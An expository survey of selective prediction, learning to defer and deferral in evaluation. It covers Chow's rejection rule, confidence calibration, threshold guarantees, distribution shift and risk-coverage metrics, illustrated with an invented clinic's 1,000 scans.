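# Abstention and Deferral in Decisions Made Under Limited Evidence

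## What does it mean to withhold a conclusion?

A decision procedure takes in evidence and returns a conclusion, such as a diagnosis, a loan decision or a verdict on whether a program works. Most procedures return a conclusion for every input, however limited the evidence, but some can withhold one. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who has contradictory test results and makes no diagnosis. The doctor may then order further tests or consult a colleague.

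Machine learning, the field that builds programs that learn from examples, has three main ways of withholding a conclusion. In selective prediction, a program answers some cases and refuses others. In learning to defer, it passes some cases to another decision maker, usually a person. In deferral in evaluation, someone tests a claim ("this software handles refunds correctly") and the test ends without a verdict. Selective prediction is the oldest, and *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) traces it to papers by C. Chow from 1957 and 1970, which treat refusing a case as an option with its own penalty. Learning to defer dates from 2018, when Madras, Pitassi and Zemel made that penalty depend on the human expert's decisions.

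### Classifiers, scores and thresholds

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. It learns from training data, which are cases that people have already marked with the right class, or label. In an invented example, a clinic's classifier labels each of 1,000 scans "disease" or "no disease". It gets 100 of them wrong, and nobody knows at the time which 100.

The clinic does have a confidence score for each scan, a number that should be higher when the label is more likely to be right. Usually the classifier computes a probability for every possible label and picks the label with the highest one, which serves as the score. A threshold turns the score into a decision to answer or not. In the notation of Ruggieri and Pugnana, *f* is the classifier and *g* is a selection function, with *g*(*x*) = 1 if the score of case *x* is above the threshold and *g*(*x*) = 0 otherwise. The program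 returns *f*(*x*) when *g*(*x*) = 1 and nothing when *g*(*x*) = 0. Coverage is the average of *g* over all cases, which is the share of cases that the model answers itself.

Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026) report in *GLiDE* how this works for a current model that picks one answer from a list of options. When they accepted every answer, 81.5% were right. A threshold of 0.8 kept 67.9% of the answers, and 95.0% of those were right. A threshold of 0.9 kept 56.0%, and 97.4% of those were right. The whole gain comes from leaving questions out, not from better answers. By subtraction, about six in ten of the answers withheld at 0.9 were also right.

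A confidence of 0.9 is meaningful only if the model is calibrated, which means that its confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be right. To calculate a model's expected calibration error, researchers group its predictions by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The paper found that an older five-layer network had confidence close to its accuracy on a set of images, while a newer 110-layer network was more accurate but far too confident. Overconfidence persists among the ten highest-ranked models on the leaderboard that includes GLiDE, where average confidence exceeds accuracy by 1.1 points for GLiDE and by 2.5 to 10.5 points for the other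 nine. GLiDE's calibration error is 2.0% overall, but it varies by subject, from 1.8% on language tasks to 7.5% on questions of knowledge.

Scores can be calibrated without ranking cases usefully. A classifier that is right nine times in ten and assigns 0.9 to every case is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help in choosing which cases to refuse because they are all the same. Conversely, scores that are all somewhat too high can still put the cases in the right order.

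### Two reasons for doubt

Suppose the classifier gives two of the clinic's scans a 0.5 probability of disease, for different reasons. One shows a kind of shadow that appears thousands of times in the training data, and half of the patients who had it turned out to be ill. The other comes from a new machine whose images look like nothing in that data.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Nobody can say whether a fair coin will land heads or tails, and studying the coin further won't help. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary settles it. Researchers call uncertainty due to chance aleatoric and uncertainty due to lack of knowledge epistemic.

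A single probability cannot distinguish knowing a coin's chance of landing heads from knowing nothing about it. Let α be that chance. If one knows that α is exactly 1/2, the probability of heads is 1/2. If one knows nothing about α and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the probability of heads is the average over those values, ∫₀¹ α dα, which is also 1/2. The two situations are alike for somebody who must bet right now, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesian statisticians often argue on this ground that the source of the doubt is irrelevant. The argument fails once a decision maker may refuse or wait, because more data can improve the prediction for the unknown coin but not for the fair one.

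Two kinds of refusal roughly match the two kinds of doubt. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call them ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. In ambiguity rejection, the model abstains on cases where it can't tell the classes apart, typically near the boundary between them. In novelty rejection, it abstains on cases that differ too much from its training data. A low confidence score catches many ambiguous cases, but detecting unfamiliar ones requires some measure of distance from the training data, because a classifier can be confident and wrong. In one example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, an image classifier wrongly labels an image "stone wall" with 87.63% certainty. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a medical system that uses novelty rejection and makes no prediction for patients younger than those in its training data.

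The match is only rough, because Hendrickx and colleagues also count cases as ambiguous when the model is too simple, for instance when it draws a straight line between classes that only a curve could separate. More training data would not fix this, but a better model would. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers measure the uncertainty of language models, describes two schools of thought. One counts any uncertainty that remains with the best model of the chosen type as irreducible, and the other objects that a different type of model would remove some of it.

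Measuring more features can reduce even the doubt about the shadow. Hüllermeier and Waegeman draw two classes that overlap when one feature is measured but separate when a second is added, and *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same point. The shadow may therefore be too ambiguous to identify from the scan alone but quite clear alongside a blood test. However, a model with more features is harder to fit and needs more training data, so some of the ambiguity turns into ignorance.

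For the clinic, then, "more evidence" can mean more facts about this patient or more labelled scans from other patients, and not all labelled scans help. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small construction. A hidden coin is flipped once. In region 0, every label is a fresh coin flip unrelated to the hidden coin, and in region 1, every label equals the hidden coin's result. The training data all come from region 0, but the task is to predict a label in region 1. A million training cases leave the uncertainty about that label at exactly one bit, while a single case from region 1 removes it. If a small share η of the training cases comes from region 1, the uncertainty barely shrinks until the training set holds roughly 1/η cases. The construction is artificial, but a clinic that keeps collecting scans from its old machine to understand the new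 one runs a similar risk.

### Three forms, and a muddle of words

The literature has no settled vocabulary for any of this. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (2024) lists five names for classifiers that may leave a case undecided, among them "classification with a reject option" and "no-decision classification". "Defer" is worse, since it changes its meaning from paper to paper:

- Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026), in *DoC*, train a model that follows a medical conversation as it unfolds. At each step it either names a diagnosis or defers, and deferring means waiting to hear more.
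- Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, use the word for transferring the patient to a clinician. Their model has a separate action, "ask", for getting one more piece of information.
- For Allahyar and colleagues, an application defers whenever a confidence score falls below its threshold, and a model abstains when it picks "I don't know" from the list of options.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) treats abstaining and deferring as a single step, in which the model defers to a human expert, a stronger model or further data collection. Yang and Wu object that "abstain" alone doesn't distinguish a patient whose case might be settled by one more answer from a patient who needs a clinician, although the next step differs. *READY or Not* (2026), on the deployment of AI agents in companies, adds that a deferral rate alone can't show whether a system is acceptable, because it doesn't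 show what happens to the deferred cases.

From here on, *withholding* means not giving a conclusion, whatever happens next. *Abstention* means that a model gives no answer on a single case, which is what most authors mean by "reject". *Deferral* means that a case passes to another decision maker, the *expert*, whose answer is then used. The expert may be a person or another model, and may well be wrong. In these terms, the model of Ge and colleagues abstains repeatedly until it has enough information, and the model of Yang and Wu defers. The one exception is the phrase *deferral in evaluation*, which means that the verdict is postponed and no case passes to an expert.

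| Form | What the procedure withholds | Who decides instead | Can more evidence end the wait? | What researchers count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective prediction | An answer on a case | Nobody, or a fixed default | No, the refusal is final | Coverage, and the error rate among answered cases |
| Learning to defer | The model's own answer on a case | The expert | No need, since the expert answers | Correct decisions by model and expert together |
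| Deferral in evaluation | A verdict on a claim | Nobody, the claim stays open | Yes | Claims supported, refuted and unresolved |

Abstention and deferral differ in the second column of answers, on who decides. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), which deals with ranking and recommendation systems, abstaining often means falling back on a default ranking or not intervening. This doesn't require knowing how good a replacement is, whereas learning to defer includes the expert's performance in the problem from the start. The difference also determines what is worth measuring. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes refusal at a fixed penalty as the special case of deferral in which the expert's loss is the same on every case.

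The "no" for selective prediction applies to the standard set-up, in which the model sees a fixed input once. If a clinic repeats a bad scan, the new scan counts as a new case. In evaluation, waiting is part of the procedure. The test procedure in *When Does a Cross-Device Run Justify PASS?* (2026) passes a claim on qualified evidence for it, fails it on qualified evidence against it and otherwise leaves it unresolved, as with a payment that is still pending. A verdict may also be withheld because the evidence conflicts. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of language models that judge claims, separates "insufficient" from "conflicting", the label for a claim with substantial evidence on both sides, and a scale that runs only from unsure to sure cannot represent that difference.

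### The clinic's 200 scans

The clinic's classifier reads 1,000 scans and makes 100 errors. A radiologist has time to read 200 of the scans, and the clinic considers two rules for choosing them.

Rule A passes on the 200 scans with the lowest confidence scores. The classifier makes 76 errors on these scans, and the radiologist would make 50.

Rule B sends the radiologist the 200 scans where the clinic expects human review to help most. On these scans, the classifier makes 60 errors and the radiologist makes 20.

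The two sets can overlap but need not be the same, because a scan that is ambiguous to the classifier is often ambiguous to a person looking at the same picture. The radiologist helps most when they have information the classifier lacks. Ruggieri and Pugnana mention knowledge and features that are unavailable to the model, such as the results of further medical tests. Rule A needs only the classifier's scores, while Rule B also needs an estimate of how well the radiologist would do on each scan.

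All three forms of withholding can occur in this clinic. The classifier abstains on the 200 scans if they go back unread, and defers if the radiologist reads them and that reading stands. The 1,000 scans may not be enough to show whether the classifier would do as well at another hospital with different machines. If they aren't, that claim stays unresolved, however high the classifier's confidence was on each scan.

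*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* reports a simulation of an arrangement much like Rule A, run on past screening records. An AI system classified each mammogram as normal or suspicious, and two thresholds determined whether the classification counted as confident. The radiologist received every unconfident case, without seeing the system's classification, and every case the system confidently classified as suspicious. The system therefore never decides a suspected cancer alone, whereas the invented clinic's classifier decides every scan it keeps, whether it classifies the patient as ill or healthy.

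## How does a classifier decide which cases to refuse?

The clinic's Rule A refuses exactly 200 scans only because the radiologist has time for 200. Without that limit, the clinic has to choose a confidence score below which it refuses a scan. Chow's original answer was to set this threshold according to how bad a refusal is.

### Chow's rule

Let a wrong answer have a loss of 1, a right answer 0 and a refusal *c*. Suppose for now that the clinic knows the true probability of each class for every scan, and let *p* be the highest of these probabilities. The best answer is the class with probability *p*. It is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so answering has an average loss of 1 − *p*, while refusing has a loss of *c*. Refusing is therefore better when 1 − *p* > *c*, or *p* < 1 − *c*. When *p* equals 1 − *c*, the two choices are equally good.

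With *c* = 0.2, five refusals are as bad as one error and the threshold is 0.8. For a scan with *p* = 0.9, the expected loss is 0.1 from answering and 0.2 from refusing, so the classifier answers. For a scan with *p* = 0.7, the expected loss from answering rises to 0.3, so it refuses. With two classes, the highest probability is never below 0.5, so refusing is never worthwhile when *c* is above 0.5. With ten classes, the highest probability can fall to 0.1, so refusing may be worthwhile for any *c* below 0.9.

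The clinic can use these penalties to check whether Rule A makes sense when nobody reads the refused scans. If the classifier answers every scan, it makes 100 errors, each with a penalty of 1, for a total of 100. If it refuses the 200 scans it is least confident about, 24 errors remain and the total penalty is 24 + 200*c*, which is 64 at *c* = 0.2 but 124 at *c* = 0.5. The two options are equal at *c* = 0.38, the classifier's error rate on those 200 scans (76 in 200). Below that value, refusing all 200 is better than refusing none, although Chow's rule might lower the total further by refusing some other number.

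Missing a disease is usually worse than raising a false alarm. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general form of the rule, which covers unequal errors too. The classifier finds the answer with the smallest expected loss and refuses if that loss exceeds the loss from refusing. Suppose a missed disease has a loss of 10, a false alarm 1 and a refusal 0.5, and let *q* be the probability of disease. The expected loss is 10*q* for "no disease" and 1 − *q* for "disease". The classifier should say "no disease" when *q* is below 0.05, say "disease" when it is above 0.5, and refuse in between. It needs to be 95% sure to clear a patient but only 50% sure to raise the alarm, so a single threshold on the highest probability no longer works.

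### Rules without a price

Often nobody can put a value on *c*. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give the example of an autopilot that disengages and returns control to the driver, which is hard to weigh against a crash. Two variants of the problem don't require *c*. One fixes the coverage and minimizes the selective risk, which is the error rate among answered cases. The other, which Pietraszek proposed in 2005, fixes the selective risk that the user will tolerate and maximizes the coverage.

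Franc and colleagues proved that both variants lead to the same form of rule as Chow's, which ranks cases by their chance of error and answers those below a cut-off. To see why, suppose a rule answers a scan with a 20% chance of error and refuses one with a 10% chance. Swapping the two would lower the risk without changing coverage, so the original rule was not optimal. The only complication arises when many cases share exactly the cut-off value, because the optimal rule may then have to answer a random subset of them to hit its target.

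The cut-off differs between the variants. A permitted risk of 5% limits the average error rate across the cases answered, so a classifier can answer some cases with more than a 5% chance of error. Suppose 900 scans each have a 2% chance of error and another 100 each have a 20% chance. Answering all of them gives 18 + 20 = 38 expected errors in 1,000, or 3.8%. A rule that maximises coverage will therefore answer all 1,000, including the 100 riskier scans.

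### Substitutes for the true probability

This assumes we know the true probabilities, which nobody does. A working system needs a score that ranks cases in roughly the same order as the true probabilities would.

The usual score comes from the last step of a neural network, which produces one number for each class. The softmax function raises *e* to each number and divides each result by their sum, so the final values are positive and add up to 1. It turns the numbers 2 and 0 into 0.88 and 0.12. Geifman and El-Yaniv call the highest value the softmax response and cite papers from 1995 and 2000 that used it to refuse cases.

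Monte Carlo dropout, a method from 2016, runs the same network many times with randomly chosen units switched off and uses the spread of the results as a measure of uncertainty. In a comparison, dropout and softmax response performed almost equally well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. On ImageNet, a larger and harder collection, softmax response had an error rate of 10% at 60% coverage, while dropout's was more than 20%.

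Another substitute is disagreement among the networks in an ensemble, which learn the same task from different random starting points. A case on which they disagree is suspect. One measure of disagreement is mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. For two classes, the entropy of a prediction *p* is *H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 0.5. If one network gives a scan a 0.1 probability of disease and another gives it 0.9, the average is 0.5 and the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If both give it 0.5, the mutual information is zero because they agree.

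Mutual information measures how much the networks in an ensemble disagree, so a scan that every network finds perfectly ambiguous gets the best possible score, although half of the answers on such scans will be wrong. The score captures uncertainty that comes from the networks' lack of knowledge but not uncertainty that comes from chance. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, saw this effect with five networks trained on 5,000 ultrasound images. Of the three scores they compared, mutual information was the worst at ranking cases by how likely the answer was to be wrong, and the highest softmax probability of the averaged prediction was the best. They kept mutual information as their main score because they wanted to study disagreement, but added a second check that also withholds an answer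 when the predicted probability of cancer is intermediate.

A score can also measure how far a case lies from the training data. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, tested this on 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. Among the 5,000 images that each score ranked as most reliable, the classifier made 8 errors with the softmax response, 48 with a simple distance score and 34 with a combination of softmax response, entropy and distance. Combining the scores therefore gave a worse ranking than the softmax response alone. However, the test used a single trained network and only familiar kinds of image, and the main reason to measure distance is to detect unfamiliar ones.

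The score must also measure uncertainty about the same output whose errors matter. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) examines programs that identify molecules from mass spectra. These programs first predict which of 4,096 chemical substructures a molecule has, then rank candidate molecules by how well they match. Uncertainty about the substructures was a poor predictor of whether the right molecule was ranked first. Uncertainty about the ranking was the best predictor, but the probability of the top candidate was also competitive and takes almost no computation.

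### Training a selector with the classifier

All these scores are added to a classifier trained to answer every case. A classifier can instead learn when to refuse during training. In 2016 Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri trained a pair of functions, a predictor *h* and a rejector *r*, using Chow's loss: 1 if *r* accepts a case and *h* gets it wrong, *c* if *r* refuses, and 0 otherwise. A separate rejector helps when the predictor is too simple. Suppose *h* can only draw a straight line between two classes, and the cases it gets wrong lie far from the line on one side. Scoring cases by their distance from the line would make these look the safest, but a separate rejector can learn to refuse that region.

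SelectiveNet, which Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced in 2019, is a deep network with one output for the label and another for the decision to answer. Training minimises the error on the cases the network selects and adds a penalty when it selects fewer than a set share, because otherwise it could achieve a low error by answering almost nothing. A third output labels every case, so that the network also learns from cases it would refuse. The desired coverage, or share of cases answered, is part of the training, so a user who wants a different coverage should retrain the network, whereas they can change a threshold on a softmax score at any time.

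Deep Gamblers (2019) and self-adaptive training (2020) followed, and both also changed the training. Newer methods are now often compared with SelectiveNet. *CRS-Triage* (2026), a paper on rating the urgency of emergency patients, includes it in a comparison on records from two collections. The best-performing score combined the model's uncertainty with the reliability of each data source and the agreement between sources. At 80% coverage on one collection, 17.1% of the accepted ratings were wrong and 5.3% of patients got too low an urgency, which was better than every competing selection method. The comparison with SelectiveNet is somewhat uneven because SelectiveNet made its own predictions, while the other methods all chose among the same ones. A comparison on the other collection avoids this problem. There, the same score had an average penalty of 0.208, against 0.239 for a rule that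 explicitly picked the cases with the lowest estimated penalty.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Even with a good ranking, the clinic must choose a threshold for refusing cases. It could try thresholds on past scans until the error rate among the answered ones falls to 5%, but that rate may be low by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 procedure accounts for this luck and requires a calibration set, which consists of labelled cases not used in training. Suppose the clinic later learns the right labels for its 1,000 scans and uses those scans as its calibration set.

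1. Fix the highest acceptable error rate, say 5%, and the acceptable chance δ that the promise turns out false, also 5% here.
2. Sort the calibration cases by confidence score and pick a candidate threshold.
3. Count the cases at or above the threshold, *m*, and the errors among them, *k*.
4. Compute an upper bound *b* on the true error rate among answered cases.
5. If *b* is below the acceptable rate, try a lower threshold, which answers more cases. If not, try a higher one.

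Step 4 uses the exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound. If the true error rate were *b*, the chance of seeing *k* or fewer errors in *m* answers would be

Σ (from *j* = 0 to *k*) of C(*m*, *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)ᵐ⁻ʲ,

where C(*m*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases out of *m*. This chance shrinks as *b* grows. The bound is the value of *b* at which it equals δ. With any higher error rate, so few errors would have been too much of a coincidence.

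In the clinic, the 800 most confident scans contain 24 errors, which is 3%. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 4.2%, so the clinic can promise an error rate of at most 5% but not 3%, even though it observed 3%. To promise 3% from 800 answers, it would need to see no more than 15 errors. Whatever the size of the calibration set, the observed error rate has to be lower than the promised one. A very small set can't support the promise at all. Even with no errors, the clinic needs 59 answered scans before it can promise 5%.

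The 4.2% bound holds for one threshold that the clinic chose in advance. If the clinic tries many thresholds, each could pass by luck, and the clinic is more likely to pick one that did. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing δ by the number of thresholds tried. Geifman and El-Yaniv keep that number small by halving the remaining range at each step, so 1,000 cases need only 10 steps. Each step then gets δ = 0.5%, and the clinic's bound rises to about 4.9%, just low enough to promise 5%. If the clinic had tried 315 rules, the bound would be about 5.8%, and it could not make that promise with the same 24 errors.

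Gogulapati tried 315 rules, and correcting for that number raised the bound on the error rate. With 1,000 calibration images, one rule accepted 846 and made 15 errors, a rate of 1.8%. The correction raised its bound from about 2.7% to 4.0%. On the test images, the rule answered 84.8% and got 2.05% of those wrong, far below the permitted 5%, so a less cautious method could have answered more. The share answered fell to 80.6% with 500 calibration images and 70.8% with 250. With 250 images, the distance score could not support a 5% guarantee.

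Testing in a fixed order avoids dividing δ. The clinic lists its thresholds beforehand from strictest to loosest, tests each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. It then uses the last threshold that passed. It can end up with a threshold whose true error rate is too high only if the first such threshold on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however long the list is. However, an early failure rules out every later threshold. If the first threshold answers only 20 scans, the upper bound on its error rate is 14% even if all 20 answers are right, so the list has to start with a threshold that answers enough scans to be able to pass.

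In Geifman and El-Yaniv's own tests, error stayed within the permitted limit with δ at only 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, with about 5,000 calibration images and a permitted error of 1%, coverage was 78.6% and the actual error on fresh images was 0.92%. Coverage was lower on harder tasks. With a permitted error of 5%, it was 96% on CIFAR-10 but only 44.5% on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. On ImageNet it was 43% with one network and 49% with a better one.

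*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) offers a newer kind of guarantee, a bound on the probability that the next answered case is wrong. The method uses the lowest threshold that keeps the risk under control on the calibration data. A stricter threshold doesn't always lower the error rate, since it may remove more right answers than wrong ones, so the proof relies on stability. This roughly means that the procedure's result depends little on any single calibration case. Users can estimate this stability by resampling their data.

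### What the promise leaves out

The clinic's 5% bound applies to the average error rate over all answered scans. Suppose 700 of the 800 answered scans come from common types of patients and contain 10 errors, while the other 100 come from patients with unusually dense tissue and contain 14. The overall error rate is 3%, but the rate for the second group is 14%. The bound also counts all errors equally, so all 24 could be missed cancers. Geifman and El-Yaniv list controlling false positives and false negatives separately as an open problem.

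The 95% refers to the draw of the calibration set, not to the certainty of each answer. If many clinics followed the procedure, each with its own scans, at most one in twenty would have a true error rate above the one it promised.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent draws from one population, but errors in medicine often cluster. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) examined rare-disease diagnosis, where a model tends to get most patients with one disease right and most patients with another wrong. Because of this clustering across 207 diagnoses, the answered cases carried only as much information as 268 to 322 independent ones, about a third of their number or less. If the clinic's errors were equally clustered, its 800 answers would carry as much information as about 275 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise just above 5% before any correction for trying several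 thresholds.

The same study tested a guarantee that allows for such clusters, with a permitted failure rate of 10%. When patients were split at random into calibration and test cases, the true risk exceeded the guaranteed limit in 13–23% of the splits. When the test cases had diseases that were absent from the calibration set, it did so in 11–44%. The second range is the relevant one for a hospital, which will regularly see diseases that its calibration set lacks.

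### How far real classifiers fall short

A threshold that comes with a guarantee can still be wasteful if the classifier ranks cases poorly. The clinic's classifier gets 900 of 1,000 scans right, so a perfect selector could answer 800 without error, but the real one makes 24 errors. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the difference between ideal and actual accuracy at a given coverage the selective-classification gap. If *a* is the classifier's accuracy on all cases and *k* is the coverage, the ideal accuracy is 1 as long as *k* ≤ *a*, and *a*/*k* beyond that, because there are no more correct answers to select. At 80% coverage the clinic's gap is 100% − 97% = 3 points. At 95% coverage the ideal selector would reach only 900/950, or 94.7%.

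They prove that the gap is no larger than the sum of five terms:

- noise in the cases themselves, such as the clinic's ambiguous shadow
- the limits of the model, which may be too simple to get some clear cases right
- ranking error, the accuracy lost because the score accepts the wrong cases
- chance variation from testing on a finite number of cases, which shrinks with the square root of that number
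- everything else, chiefly imperfect training and a change in the data

The sum of the terms is an upper limit on the gap, so it may be larger than the gap itself. The terms also affect one another. For example, a larger model often ranks cases better too. The list is most useful for finding out what to fix, since a better score won't help a model that is too simple.

Rabanser and Papernot varied the terms one at a time. On image collections, larger networks came closer to the ideal curve, while images that human labellers disagreed on moved the curve away from it. They found the same pattern in two sizes of Google's language model Gemma 3, tested on multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects. Averaged over all coverage levels, the gap from the ideal curve was 10.7 points for the smaller model and 8.2 for the larger. The smaller model's gap was 1.8 points on the easiest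 quarter of the questions and 31.6 on the noisiest quarter.

Their most practical finding is that better calibration need not reduce the gap. Many methods for correcting overconfidence only rescale the scores, for example by turning every 0.9 into 0.8 and every 0.8 into 0.7. The cases stay in the same order, so the classifier accepts the same ones at a given coverage and the gap doesn't change. The most popular method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw output for each class by a constant before the softmax step. With three or more classes, this can occasionally swap the order of two cases. In one constructed example, two cases score 0.576 and 0.512 before division by 3, and 0.411 and 0.428 after it. Such swaps are rare, and in the experiments temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five independently trained networks reduced the gap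 the most, because the average puts cases in a different order.

To check whether a better ranking is possible, Rabanser and Papernot trained a small second network to predict, from the classifier's internal features, whether its answer was wrong. If this network predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the features contain information about errors that the confidence score leaves out. The second network barely improved on the confidence scores on CIFAR-10, but it did much better than the plain and temperature-scaled softmax scores on CIFAR-100. On a collection of car photographs, it improved on every score except the ensemble's.

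### When the data change

The threshold and the guarantee are both set using past cases. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on images that they increasingly blurred or otherwise corrupted, and separately tested a tumour classifier on slides from a different hospital. The more the data differed from the training set, the further accuracy fell below the ideal curve, because the cases the classifier was confident about were no longer the easy ones.

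Two medical studies from 2026 fixed a complete system, including its thresholds, and tested it on images from other sources. In *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026) trained classifiers on photographs of the back of the eye from two hospitals in Bangladesh. They set a threshold meant to give 95% accuracy on the cases the system answered, then kept it unchanged for two outside collections, JSIEC and RFMiD. Sadib and colleagues tested their ultrasound system, which either recommends a biopsy, advises against one or leaves the image to a radiologist. They set its thresholds so that at least 95% of the nodules it recommended for biopsy would be cancerous, then ran it on 614 images from another collection, TN3K.

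| Test images | Share answered | Right among the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs, same source as training | 88% | 94.7% |
| Eye photographs, JSIEC | 67% | 85.0% |
| Eye photographs, RFMiD | 59% | 66.5% |
| Thyroid ultrasound, same source as training | 69% | 95.1% of biopsy recommendations |
| Thyroid ultrasound, TN3K | 37% | 62.4% of biopsy recommendations |

In every case the system refused more of the unfamiliar images, as it should, but still far too few. On RFMiD it refused 41% of the photographs instead of 12%, and a third of the answers it did give were wrong. Sourav and colleagues had looked at results on both outside collections while developing the system, which would normally make its measured performance look better than it really is.

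The drop for the thyroid images has two causes. Cancers make up 71% of the original collection but only 38% of TN3K, so a larger share of alarms would be false even if the system worked as well as before. By the study's counts, this alone would lower the 95.1% to about 83%. The rest of the drop, to 62.4%, comes from worse performance on the new images. A stricter policy, which set thresholds to let only half of the original images past the disagreement check, did somewhat better on TN3K. It got 76.6% of its biopsy recommendations right but left 83.7% of the images to the radiologist.

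*Selective Surgical Action-Center Localization* (2026), which covers finding the point of action in surgical images, also kept its thresholds fixed. Mean coverage on new sources stayed close to the target, but coverage of the individual sources varied widely. According to the paper, scores can shift up or down on new data without changing order. Such a shift doesn't affect a user who always answers the top 80% of a batch, but a user who applies a fixed score threshold of 0.8 will answer many more cases or far fewer. Rescaling the scores therefore matters when a threshold is reused on new data, even though it doesn't change the ranking.

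*Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains in its review of the theory that guaranteeing a classifier's performance when the data changes requires us either to assume something about the change or to let the classifier decline some cases. One line of work since 2020 therefore lets the classifier refuse the test cases it can't label reliably. Another lets it reject the whole batch of new data if the batch looks too different from the training data.

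The clinic with a new scanner can most easily spot a problem by watching the classifier's refusal rate, which doesn't require knowing any right answers. If the classifier suddenly refuses 400 scans in 1,000 instead of 200, something has changed. A steady rate proves little, though, because the classifier may be confidently wrong. To renew its promise, the clinic has to label scans from the new machine and run the calibration again. If it fixed a single threshold in advance and found at most four errors in 200 answered scans, it could again promise an error rate of at most 5% on the scans the classifier answers.

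## What do the scores of an abstaining classifier measure?

The clinic's 5% promise covers only the scans that its classifier answers. The same 24 errors give a lower rate, 2.4%, when counted over all 1,000 scans. Researchers who compare many classifiers also want a measure that doesn't depend on one clinic's threshold. Several such measures are in use, and they can rank the same classifiers differently.

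### Two error rates

Selective risk is the error rate among answered cases, the conditional probability P(wrong | answered). Generalized risk is the share of all cases that the classifier answers and gets wrong, the joint probability P(wrong and answered). Both have the number of wrong answers as the numerator, but selective risk divides it by the number of answers and generalized risk by the number of cases. Generalized risk is therefore selective risk times coverage.

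| | Scans answered | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| Rule A | 800 | 24 | 3% | 2.4% |
| Rule B | 800 | 40 | 5% | 4% |

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) match the two rates to different users. A patient who has just received an answer wants the selective risk, because the classifier has already accepted her scan. Someone judging the whole system before any scans arrive wants the generalized risk, which is the share of all patients who will get a wrong answer that nobody catches.

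A stricter threshold also affects the two rates differently. If the clinic refused another 100 scans under Rule A and the classifier had been right about all of them, selective risk would rise from 3% to 3.4% (24 in 700), while generalized risk would stay at 2.4%. Refusing more cases can never raise generalized risk, because it adds no wrong answers.

Rule B looks worse on both measures, but unlike system accuracy, neither includes the radiologist's readings of the other 200 scans.

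### One number for all thresholds

Researchers draw a risk–coverage curve by sorting the cases by confidence and computing the selective risk for the most confident case alone, then for the top two, and so on until every case is included. The area under this curve, AURC, is the average of these selective risks, and lower is better. If the clinic's confidence scores were useless, selective risk would be about 10% at every coverage, and AURC would also be about 10%. If every right answer had a higher score than every wrong one, the risk would stay at zero up to 90% coverage and AURC would be about 0.5%.

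AURC dates from 2018 and has become the most common summary of its kind. Traub and colleagues object that selective risk is the wrong quantity to average. At low coverage, selective risk is calculated from very few cases, so a single confident error can dominate the result.

If ten ranked cases include one error and it is in last place, selective risk is zero for the first nine steps and 10% at the end, so AURC, the average of these risks, is 1%. If the error is in first place, selective risk starts at 100%, then falls to 50%, 33%, 25% and so on down to 10%, and AURC is 29.3%. The same error therefore adds about 29 times as much to AURC in first place as in last.

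Traub and colleagues propose averaging the generalized risk instead, and call the result AUGRC. If the error is in last place, AUGRC is again 1%. If the error is in first place, AUGRC is 10%, because one case in ten is answered and wrong at every step. AUGRC rises by one point for each place the error moves up, whereas AURC rises by 1.1 points when the error moves from tenth place to ninth and by 10 points when it moves from second to first.

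In general, an error in place *t* among *N* cases adds (1/*N*)(1/*t* + 1/(*t* + 1) + … + 1/*N*) to AURC and (*N* − *t* + 1)/*N*² to AUGRC. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, showed that in a very large collection the error's weight in AURC, the sum in parentheses, approaches −ln(1 − *G*), where *G* is the share of cases with lower confidence. An error in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, one ranked above 99% of the other cases has a weight of 4.6, and there is no upper limit. On the same scale, the weight in AUGRC is *G*, so no error can count more than twice as much as one in the middle.

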